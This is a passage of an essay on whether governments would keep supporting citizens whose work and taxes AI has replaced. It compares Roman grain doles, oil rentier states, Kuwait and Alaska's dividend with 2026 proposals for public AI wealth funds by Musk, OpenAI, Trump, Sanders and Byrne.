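*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument most fully. Governments answer to citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments can't function without citizens' taxes, labour and service in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than elections to keep governments on the side of their citizens, and that people overlook it because no government has ever been free of it. Like Tan's work on the Roman citizen tax, the paper draws on Charles Tilly.

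AI could supply all three. About 60 percent of income in the United States goes to workers, a share that has barely moved in a century. If AI systems did most of the work, that money would go to whoever owned them, and the government would have to collect its taxes from those owners. Automated weapons and surveillance could replace soldiers and police. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors and governments adopt it to keep up with rival states.

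Kulveit and colleagues accept that the government would deal with poverty for a time if it taxed AI profits and paid an income to everyone who had lost their wages. But they point out that citizens would then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them for revenue, which would give it economic leverage over them. They describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces, and a harsher one in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

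Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar case about the rich and describes the outcome as an unlikely but catastrophic risk. European elites gave workers votes and welfare in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and riots could stop production. Even feudal lords depended on the peasants who grew their food, but owners who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to pay for a basic income or public schools. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm, build and cook for the family. The state has nothing to tax because the family sells nothing.

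Other writers compare AI with oil. They argue that a government looks after people who bring in revenue or who can threaten its power, so a government funded by oil neglects schools and wages because it gains little from them. They expect AI to be worse, since it could replace both oil workers and government officials, and it would never run out.

The argument shows that governments would lose one reason to support people, but not that the support would stop. Rome began to subsidise its citizens' grain only after they had stopped paying the property levy. The subsidy lasted for centuries, even though, if Tan is right, the citizens had lost some of their influence over the men who governed them.

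### Cheques or shares

Betteridge thinks the usual proposals for a universal income avoid the question of who owns the machines. People on the left have long wanted a basic income so that workers could refuse bad jobs. The version he attributes to Silicon Valley leaves the models, data and computing power with their current owners and replaces dependence on an employer with dependence on the state. He also doubts the state would answer to the recipients. He cites the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and whose associates now hold or influence public office.

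Betteridge's point about ownership is stronger than his Roman history, since a people made manageable by grain would hardly have burned down the senate house. Roman politics supports him on ownership. Rushmer found that senators tolerated cheap grain far more readily than land reform. They could accept a law that spent provincial taxes on bread because it did not touch their estates.

Giving everyone shares in AI companies would seem to answer Betteridge only in part. An owner can defend his property in court, whereas a government can reduce a payment by passing a budget, but owners can lose their position too. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europe's aristocrats owned most of the land, dominated politics and had money to invest. Within about two centuries they were a minor force in most countries. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, often built up by newcomers who started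 with small loans and reinvested their profits. Even landowners who spread their money widely missed most of these gains. Shareholders also have little control over the managers who run a company from day to day, and would understand even less of what AI managers were doing.

Suppose people own the whole economy at the start, and each time it doubles, their capital grows by only 50 percent because newcomers take the other half of its gain. After ten doublings the economy is 1,024 times larger, and the original owners hold under 6 percent of it but are 58 times richer than when they started. On these assumptions, they lose influence but keep their livelihood. Governments could slow the process by forbidding AI systems to own property, so that every gain went to some person, but a few people might still collect nearly all the gains.

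### Votes, force and plenty

People in a democracy could vote to tax AI or to own it publicly, and a majority that had lost its wages would have good reason to do so. Politicians already compete for the votes of people the state doesn't need as workers or soldiers, most clearly pensioners. But pensioners have allies among workers, most of whom expect to draw a pension one day, and people living on an AI income might lack such allies.

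Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but decide less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to write laws and interpret existing ones, and companies could use their profits to shape opinion and policy. This is a reasonable worry, but it depends on voters failing to act early, while they still have labor and taxes to withhold.

A related reply is that states don't depend on the generosity of companies, because they collect taxes by force. A company owns a data centre only in the sense that the state's courts and police will keep others out of it, and the state can demand a share. Rome likewise forced Egyptian villagers to send it their wheat.

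Force is less useful against a company in another country. Carvalho expects a few firms in the United States and China to dominate the industry, and other governments would struggle to tax them, because a multinational can charge its local branches for using ideas it has registered in a tax haven. These companies, or their home governments, could also cut a country off from AI systems that its economy depended on. Even with a democratic government, people there might then be in Rome's position in 397, when Gildo held back the grain from Africa. Carvalho allows for a better outcome, in which powerful AI turns out to be cheap and every country can run its own.

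The remaining reply is that AI would create so much wealth that supporting people would cost almost nothing. Paying each of 340 million Americans 12,000 dollars a year would cost about 4.1 trillion dollars, or about 14 percent of a 30-trillion-dollar economy. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payment would take 1.4 percent. The Roman dole was also cheap compared with what Augustus spent on his army. The calculation assumes that 12,000 dollars would still buy what it buys now, but it would buy less if AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity.

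Even when support is cheap, rulers may not provide it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

### What oil money has done

Countries like these are the main modern evidence for the AI argument. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi defined a rentier state as one that receives its income directly from foreigners, while only a few of its people help to produce that income and the rest distribute or spend it. By that definition, the Roman republic after 167 BC looks much like a rentier state, with income from provinces instead of oil.

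In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries with large oil exports were markedly less democratic, even after controlling for region, religion and income. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments could tax little and spend freely, which reduced the pressure on them to answer to the public; they could afford stronger security forces; and their economies grew without the schooling and new kinds of work that often go with democracy.

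Such comparisons make it hard to tell cause from coincidence. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using records that went back as far as 1800. They found no sign that oil had held back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, they judged that only eight might have suffered politically from that reliance.

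Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, then reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis on the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the larger producers. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had not compared their 53 countries with countries that lacked resources, most of which had moved further towards democracy over the same years.

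Their explanation for the change is that a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments in the producing countries nationalised the industry or forced better contracts and began receiving the money themselves. If this is right, the political harm comes from a government having a large income that its citizens don't supply. AI companies that kept their profits would cause different problems, such as poor governments facing very rich firms. A government that taxed those profits heavily enough to support everybody would look more like the oil states after 1980, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

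Later research mostly supports a narrower claim than Ross's original one. Lall filled the gaps in the historical data with statistical estimates and sided with Andersen and Ross. Ross (2015) found robust evidence in a review of the field that oil helps dictatorships last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, agree on that point, though they see no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no reliable long-run effect on any of several measures of democracy.

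The effect of oil wealth on a democracy seems to depend heavily on what the country was like before the money arrived. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found that oil appears to harm democracy if one ignores the institutions those countries already had. Swenson and Schmoll report in *Ballots over Barrels* that politics in Guyana has carried on much as before, despite the recent discovery of a great deal of oil there. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969, and it has since saved more than 300,000 dollars for each citizen. This is encouraging for established democracies. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs its people.

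*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil output had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the general trend among oil producers. Government revenue dropped, protests for democracy became more common, and state violence did not increase in response. These countries became freer as their governments ran short of money, which would not happen with a source of income that kept growing.

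### Why some rulers shared it

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) argues that some oil states are more generous than others because their rulers feared subversive movements. Oman's rulers, for example, faced a left-wing insurgency in the 1960s and 1970s and built schools and clinics to win people over. Eibl and Hertog compared oil states worldwide that had faced such threats with similar ones that had not, and found that subversive movements led rulers to provide welfare for the mass of the population. Finley similarly read the free grain at Rome as something the poor had won through struggle.

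Oman's record contradicts the claim by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The paper calls on governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to. But the reason for Oman's generosity is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to live on an AI income. If rulers share wealth because they fear revolt, anything that makes revolt impossible also removes their reason to share.

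Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that sharing a large part of the oil money can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can provoke it. They also conclude that paying people directly prevents conflict better than paying regional governments.

### Kuwait's gift of 2011

In January 2011 the emir of Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, about 3,600 dollars, to each of the country's roughly 1.1 million citizens, along with free staple foods for more than a year. Foreigners, who made up about two thirds of the population and did most of the work in private companies, got nothing. The gift officially marked fifty years of independence and twenty years since the country's liberation from Iraq, but the emir announced it three days after protesters drove the president of Tunisia from power, and many observers took it as a payment to prevent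 unrest.

The emir's motive is unclear from the timing, since the anniversaries were real and a ruler would plan for them. Augustus's motives are similarly hard to judge. The gift did not keep Kuwait quiet for long. That November, while Kuwaitis were still receiving free food, protesters angry about corruption broke into the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks.

Kuwaitis could press their government in this way because they had an elected parliament, which was unusual in the Gulf. In May 2024 a later emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens still paid no income tax, and most of those with jobs still worked for the state. Similarly, in AD 14 Tiberius took the choice of magistrates away from Roman voters but kept the grain distributions. Neither case proves that these benefits kept people quiet, since both rulers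 also had soldiers, and many Kuwaitis had grown tired of the deadlock between parliament and ministers.

### Alaska's dividend and the cut of 2016

Alaska is the better comparison for a democracy, because its voters have defended an income of this kind for more than forty years, with only partial success. In 1976 they amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a savings fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay an equal yearly dividend to almost everyone, including children, who has lived there for a full calendar year. Legislators had abolished the state income tax shortly before the payments began. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the earnings on public services, 83 percent said no.

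The price of oil fell from over 100 dollars a barrel in 2014 to under 30 in early 2016, and Alaska ran a deficit of several billion dollars. That June the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the state's dividend. Each resident received 1,022 dollars instead of about 2,050 under the legal formula, so a family of four lost over 4,000 dollars. The cut took the same amount from everyone and therefore a larger share of income from the poor, whereas an income tax would have taken more from the rich.

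A state senator and two former legislators sued over the dividend, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them because the legislature must approve the money every year and the governor may veto it. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. The citizens of Samos guarded against this danger by fining anyone who proposed spending their grain fund on something else.

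Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost. Dunleavy tried to fund this by cutting public services, including the state university, and angry residents began a campaign to remove him. The legislature would not pay the full amount. No dividend from 2016 to 2025 followed the formula, and the 2025 payment was $1,000.

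The pressure that persuaded Augustus to keep the dole also appeared in Alaska's 2018 election. Competition between politicians has stopped anyone from abolishing the dividend, but it has not protected the dividend's size, because recipients also use schools, roads and hospitals, and they disagree about which to give up. The dividend is a small part of most Alaskans' income. People with nothing else to live on would have fought harder against halving it, and would have suffered far more from the cut.

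### Slaves and machines

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has imagined a hopeful "Digital Athens" in which machines do the work that slaves once did and everybody else is free for art and politics. Carvalho objects that this comparison takes the survival of democracy for granted. Athenian history supports this objection. Slavery gave some citizens leisure, but the poor kept their share in government partly because the city depended on the warships they rowed. *The Constitution of the Athenians*, a fifth-century BC pamphlet hostile to democracy, admits that the poor deserved their power for this reason.

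The comparison with slaves helps explain bargaining power. A slave, like a machine, earned no wage and had no vote, so the owner kept whatever the work produced beyond the cost of upkeep. Owners who could buy slaves had less need to please free workers, who had to accept low pay or look elsewhere.

Most of the grain for the Roman dole was tax from provincial farmers, many of them free people or tenants who would otherwise have eaten or sold it. The recipients therefore lived partly at the expense of other poor people. Comparing them to people living on AI-generated income is misleading on this point, because that income need not be taken from the poor. Data centres do, however, compete with households for electricity and land.

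Slaves were also expensive to keep, so free labourers could still find work. A company that has trained one AI system can run thousands of copies for the price of the computing power, whereas nobody could copy a skilled slave. This makes AI a much more dangerous competitor for workers than slaves were.

Finally, slaves could change sides, as those who joined Alaric did, and others gained their freedom and collected the grain themselves. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, but nobody expects them to become recipients of the distributed income.

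### Taxes, work and army service

People living on AI income would have more power than Roman grain recipients in some ways and less in others. The Roman recipients also lost a good deal of power between the time of the Gracchi and that of the emperors.

| What recipients could use | Rome, 123 BC | Rome, AD 100 | A democracy living on AI income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes to withhold | No regular direct tax | No regular direct tax | Little, once wages are gone |
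| Income of their own | Wages and small trade | Wages and small trade | Little or none |
| Army service to refuse | Yes | Very little | Little, if forces are automated |
| A vote | Yes | No longer of any weight | Yes |
| Riot | Yes | Yes, mostly over food | Depends on the police |

Romans kept working while they received grain, but automation would take away work. A man who lost his place on the grain list was poorer, but he still had his trade. Someone whose whole income came from the government would have nothing to fall back on, and would have more reason to avoid displeasing it. Savings, land or a share in a local business would help, as would any work that people still preferred humans to do.

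Roman workers, however, gained little political leverage from earning wages. A dockworkers' strike could have delayed the city's food, but the strikers would have been among the first to go hungry, and no ancient source records one at Rome. Modern workers have far more leverage to lose to automation. Those in power stations, hospitals and transport can bring a country to a halt within days, and their unions have used that threat to win benefits for people who could never strike.

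Army service gave Romans more leverage under the republic, when tribunes could obstruct conscription to put pressure on the consuls. Under Augustus the legions became a professional force of long-serving soldiers, few of them from Rome. The grain recipients therefore lost this leverage without any automation, but the emperors kept feeding them for centuries.

The most important difference is the vote. People in a democracy who came to rely on AI income would start out closer to the citizens who passed Gracchus's law than to the men on Augustus's list. But Roman voters lost their power to generals with armies. Caesar and Augustus first had to win over tens of thousands of soldiers, which an elected government that controlled an automated army would not need to do.

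### Riots and automated policing

Crowds at Rome won food and the dismissal of officials, but never regained their elections. Their success depended heavily on the soldiers, who obeyed Nero in AD 61. In AD 190, by Herodian's account, some soldiers sided with the crowd against Cleander. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that human police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government can't do too much harm to the families its forces come from. Automated forces, by contrast, would obey whoever commanded them.

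The best evidence so far comes from China. Carvalho reports that the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that local governments there bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced it. China has exported the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. These findings concern places where the police are still human and the press is not free, so they are better evidence of what cameras do for an existing police state than of whether cameras can create one.

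Automation could also protect people from their rulers. Designers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, whereas in AD 190 nobody knew which side the infantry would take until people began throwing stones. A parliament could require that no single person control an automated force and that outsiders inspect its instructions. The protection would then depend on who held the passwords, as the Roman distribution in 58 BC depended on Sextus Cloelius, who held the granary keys and answered only to Clodius.

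Theodosius stopped the bread for all of Antioch in 387, so the bishop pleaded for the whole city. With facial recognition, a government could match protesters' faces to a payment register and cut off their payments one by one, within minutes. Their neighbours would still be paid, so they would have less reason to complain.

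## Proposals of 2026 for sharing income from AI

Between April and August 2026, politicians and company heads in the United States and Britain proposed at least five ways to give the public an income from AI. The proposals ranged in length from a post on X to a bill with penalties for failing to pay. By early December, none had paid out any money. They differ mainly in whether the public would own something or only receive money, and in who could later take either away.

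### Musk's federal cheques

In the mid-April post that Betteridge answered with his essay on the grain dole, Elon Musk promised that the federal cheques would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods far faster than the money supply grew. This suggests that he expects the government to create the money rather than raise it through taxes. He did not say how much the cheques would be. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours (Washington Times, 2026).

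If "high" means $50,000 a year, paying 340 million people would cost $17 trillion, more than half of a $30 trillion economy. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that the scheme would bankrupt any government that tried it, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. He is right about an economy of today's size, but in one ten times larger the payments would take less than 6 percent of output. However, workers could lose their jobs long before output had grown that much. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist grants that Musk's forecast about inflation could come true, but calls it wishful thinking.

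Recipients would own nothing under this plan, and would have only their ordinary votes to defend the cheque with.

### OpenAI's fund and the offer of 5 percent

OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April, including a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). Investing beyond AI is sensible. If competition forces AI companies to cut their prices, much of the profit from replacing workers will go to the banks, shops and insurers that replaced them, and a fund holding only AI shares would miss it.

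OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) leaves policymakers and companies to decide where the fund's money would come from. It doesn't name a manager for the fund or give citizens a vote in it. OpenAI calls the ideas early and exploratory. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants.

Gardels reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If companies paid in new shares and a fund kept them all, the fund would own 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

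In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a fund that would work like Alaska's Permanent Fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, every American would get about $6 a year.

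The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Neither side had announced a deal by early December.

### Trump's "partnership"

President Trump had already taken up the idea in June, when he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. He also promised that the public would become "very rich".

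Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. Semafor reported in June that they had not decided. Vice President Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets early instead of income later.

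The choice of account would determine who benefits. Shares held in children's accounts would do little for a 50-year-old who lost her job to an AI system, unless she had children and they shared the money with her.

In February 2025 Trump ordered a plan, due within 90 days, for a national wealth fund (White House, *Donald J. Trump Orders Plan for a United States Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 2025). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Trump's government did take 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, which made the stake worth roughly as much as 5 percent of OpenAI. Without a fund, the government had no channel for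 paying any of that gain to citizens.

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz point out in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a president who gets shares by private agreement can also give them up that way. They expect such deals to produce shares without votes. The emperors had similar discretion, and gave out extra grain and cash when they chose.

### Sanders's bill

On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, by far the most detailed of the proposals. The bill builds on an article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argued that companies could pay tax in stock instead of cash.

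The tax would fall on companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics. Each would hand over half of its equity within 90 days, and a company that crossed the threshold later would owe the same. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the conservative think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, so someone who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5. Companies with other lines of business, such as advertising or cars, would have to split off their AI work first.

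Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. One party could hold up to four seats, which is a majority. The commission would also put its own people on every company's board and order them to pursue worker welfare, public safety and other goals even when this reduces profit.

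Citizens would not elect any of these people, whereas the Athenians elected the ten men who sold their public grain. Citizens would influence these officials through the president and the Senate. That is more influence than a Roman on the register had over the prefect of the grain supply, but it is quite indirect.

Each year the fund would pay 5 percent of its market value to the Treasury, for direct payments and for "other measures" such as health care, education and housing. The bill would forbid using the money to bail out AI companies, but it has nothing as strict as the Samian fine for proposing to divert the grain fund. Future Congresses could move money from the direct payments to the other measures without changing the law's purpose. The press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promises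 the payment to "everyone in America", while the summary refers to "the American people", which leaves out millions of foreign residents.

*‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but they don't take over until January 2027, when all unpassed bills lapse. Sanders would then have to reintroduce the bill, and it would still need Trump's signature.

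### What the dividend would buy

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people if all of it were paid out in cheques rather than spent on health care, schools or housing.

The US government's poverty guideline for 2025 was $15,650 a year for a person living alone and $32,150 for a family of four. The dividend would cover less than 7 percent of the first and about 13 percent of the second. The Roman ration covered between a third and two thirds of a household's grain, but grain was only part of the cost of living, so the ration's value is a fairer comparison. It was worth 180 to 210 sesterces a year, about a quarter of the roughly 750 that a family in Rome needed for everything, and Romans could not live on it. By this rough measure, the dividend would cover about half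 as large a share of a poor American family's needs as the ration covered of a Roman family's.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies Sanders would tax | $700 billion | $103 |
| 50% of the same companies (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $1,029 |
| Enough to lift a family of four with no other income to the poverty line | $55 trillion | $8,040 |

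For a half share to fill the last row, AI companies would have to be worth about $110 trillion, nearly eight times their value by Sanders's figures. Growth on that scale is possible if AI does most of the world's work, which is also when people would need the money.

The fund would need cash to make its payments. Munis notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable in June, and companies without profits rarely pay dividends. When reporters asked Sanders about this, he replied, "We will see what happens," and added that the public could not lose money on stock it had not paid for. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund could borrow against its shares or sell 5 percent of them each year. Selling at that rate would cut its holding from 50 percent of each company to about 30 percent in ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its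 influence, but that works only if the sales stay small. The public's share of the votes would shrink with each sale, though the cheques could keep growing if share prices rose by more than about 5 percent a year.

Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses if AI shares fell. But recipients would lose too, because their payment is a percentage of the shares' market price. Fortune (2026) lists this kind of risk among the questions facing any such fund, since AI companies burn through cash and their prospects are uncertain. An advantage of tying payments to share prices is that AI shares would probably rise most if AI replaced a great many workers, so the payment would tend to grow when more people needed it.

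### Byrne's British fund

Britain has few AI companies of the size that Sanders wants to tax, so Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, proposes another source of income in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). He suggests expanding the government's existing Sovereign AI Fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gain when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private company create value.

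Byrne is thinking of electricity in particular. Britain had at least 500 data centres, and in July the energy regulator reported that 315 more projects had applied for grid connections, though some were probably speculative. Grid operators were offering some companies connection dates as late as 2033. A government that can connect a data centre years sooner could ask for shares in return.

Byrne's plan would give the public the kind of leverage that Rome's shipowners had, at least until a company's power was connected. After that, the company would have less reason to be generous, so the fund would need to secure its share in the contract. A company could also build in another country, which limits the price Britain could ask.

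Byrne wants the fund partly because he thinks people will resist AI if they expect nothing from it. He cites a King's College London poll from May in which 65 percent of the public thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent thought society would share them fairly. He made the proposal as a backbencher in August, and it was not government policy.

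### Shares without control

Shareholders do not always have a say in how their company is run. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation owns 26 percent of the shares and appoints and removes every director, according to Forkast, while Microsoft owns about 27 percent and appoints none. The government's shares in Intel carry no voting rights.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the plan Anthropic filed that month to sell shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so an investor who bought all the remaining shares could still be outvoted. A government with 5 percent of the remaining shares would cast about 2.5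 percent of the votes on those matters if those shares all voted equally.

Shareholders without control still own their shares and can sell them. But directors decide whether a company pays a dividend, so a public fund without enough votes to overrule them could not force them to pay one. A 5 percent public stake in such a company would therefore be closer to Musk's cheque than to a vote in the Athenian assembly, although it would be harder to cancel than the cheque.

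Sanders's bill tries to get around this by taking half of every class of share and overriding company rules on issuing them. It isn't clear how that would work when a single share carries a majority of the votes. Issuing a second, identical share would presumably split that majority between the founders and the commission, so that neither could act alone.

### A government with shares to protect

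The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but oppose his method. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that a government that owned AI shares would want the companies to grow, and would therefore be lax about regulation, workers' rights and competition. They point to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and argue that the country's dependence on those companies has held back its action on climate change. Leddy quotes DeHaven making a similar case from the right, that the government can't be neutral when it buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies if it also owns them.

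Bearer-Friend and Polcz would answer that the commission, with its seats on every board, could block harmful decisions from the inside. They describe it as modelled on the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates with some independence from politicians. This is a fair answer about the commissioners but a weaker one about the voters. If a safety rule knocked 10 percent off the value of AI companies, everyone's dividend would fall by about $100 a year, or $400 for a family of four, and voters would complain to their politicians.

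Norway is a less clear example than it looks, because it also sells and taxes its own oil and would have had a reason to protect the industry even without owning shares. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax AI, for instance through Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy data centres use, but a government that relied on that levy would also gain from more data centres. Still, a tax should distort policy less, because tax receipts change slowly, while share prices drop the day a government announces a strict rule.

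Schneier and Nathan Sanders also want governments to build their own AI models, as Swiss public institutions have done with Apertus, so that private companies have to match a public standard. Apertus is well behind the leading models. A public model would not pay anyone an income, but it would give citizens some control over the technology, which no payment scheme does.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, worries that rival companies might stop competing if one commission had representatives with the same goals on their boards. For this reason, US law generally bans one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. The bill would forbid the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive behaviour, but the think tank doubts that anybody could enforce this.

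### Gifts from the companies

Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary stakes a form of corruption, in which AI companies bribe Trump to hold off regulation. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The Decoder adds that a government with a stake in OpenAI would be more likely to bail it out. Even some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

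The timing is suspicious because the Financial Times story appeared days after Washington had delayed one of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI had proposed a public fund in April, and Altman had spoken of the idea before that. A company that always has business pending with the government will look as if it is seeking favors whenever it makes such an offer. Altman also wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", though that is easy for him to say.

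It is safer to judge a gift of shares by its terms than by the giver's motive. If Congress accepted the shares by law and promised nothing in return, the government would remain free to regulate. Under a private deal, the public would not know what the president had given up. Gracchus's grain law had the same advantage over grain from a rich man like Maelius.

### Whose wealth, and whether it would leave

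David Sacks, who used to lead Trump's AI policy, calls Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warns against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. DeHaven's more precise objection is that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares that belong to somebody. Sanders replies that the public already has a claim because AI companies trained their models on the writing, pictures and conversations of millions of people. Piso and Gracchus had a similar disagreement about the Roman treasury.

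The courts might have to settle whether the government may take half of a company at once without compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on. That decision supports taxing companies in something other than cash, but it does not settle the question of compensation.

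The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad to escape it if the company was managed from the United States or had mostly the same shareholders as before the move. This should keep existing companies subject to the tax, since their staff, customers and data centres are hard to move in 90 days. The tax also cannot undo their past investments, because it falls on what they have already built.

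The tax would affect new companies differently because it is permanent for them. The founder of an AI business in California would know that half of it would go to the government once its AI sales passed $200 million a year. Investors would want about twice the expected return to put up the same money. Founders could instead start in London or Singapore, where the rules against moving abroad would not reach them, or they could sell their companies before reaching that threshold to one of the giants that had already paid the tax. Such sales would leave the industry in fewer hands, which is the opposite of what Sanders wants. A lower rate would make both options less attractive, and so would taking the shares gradually, as Altman's proposal would at 2.5 percent a year.
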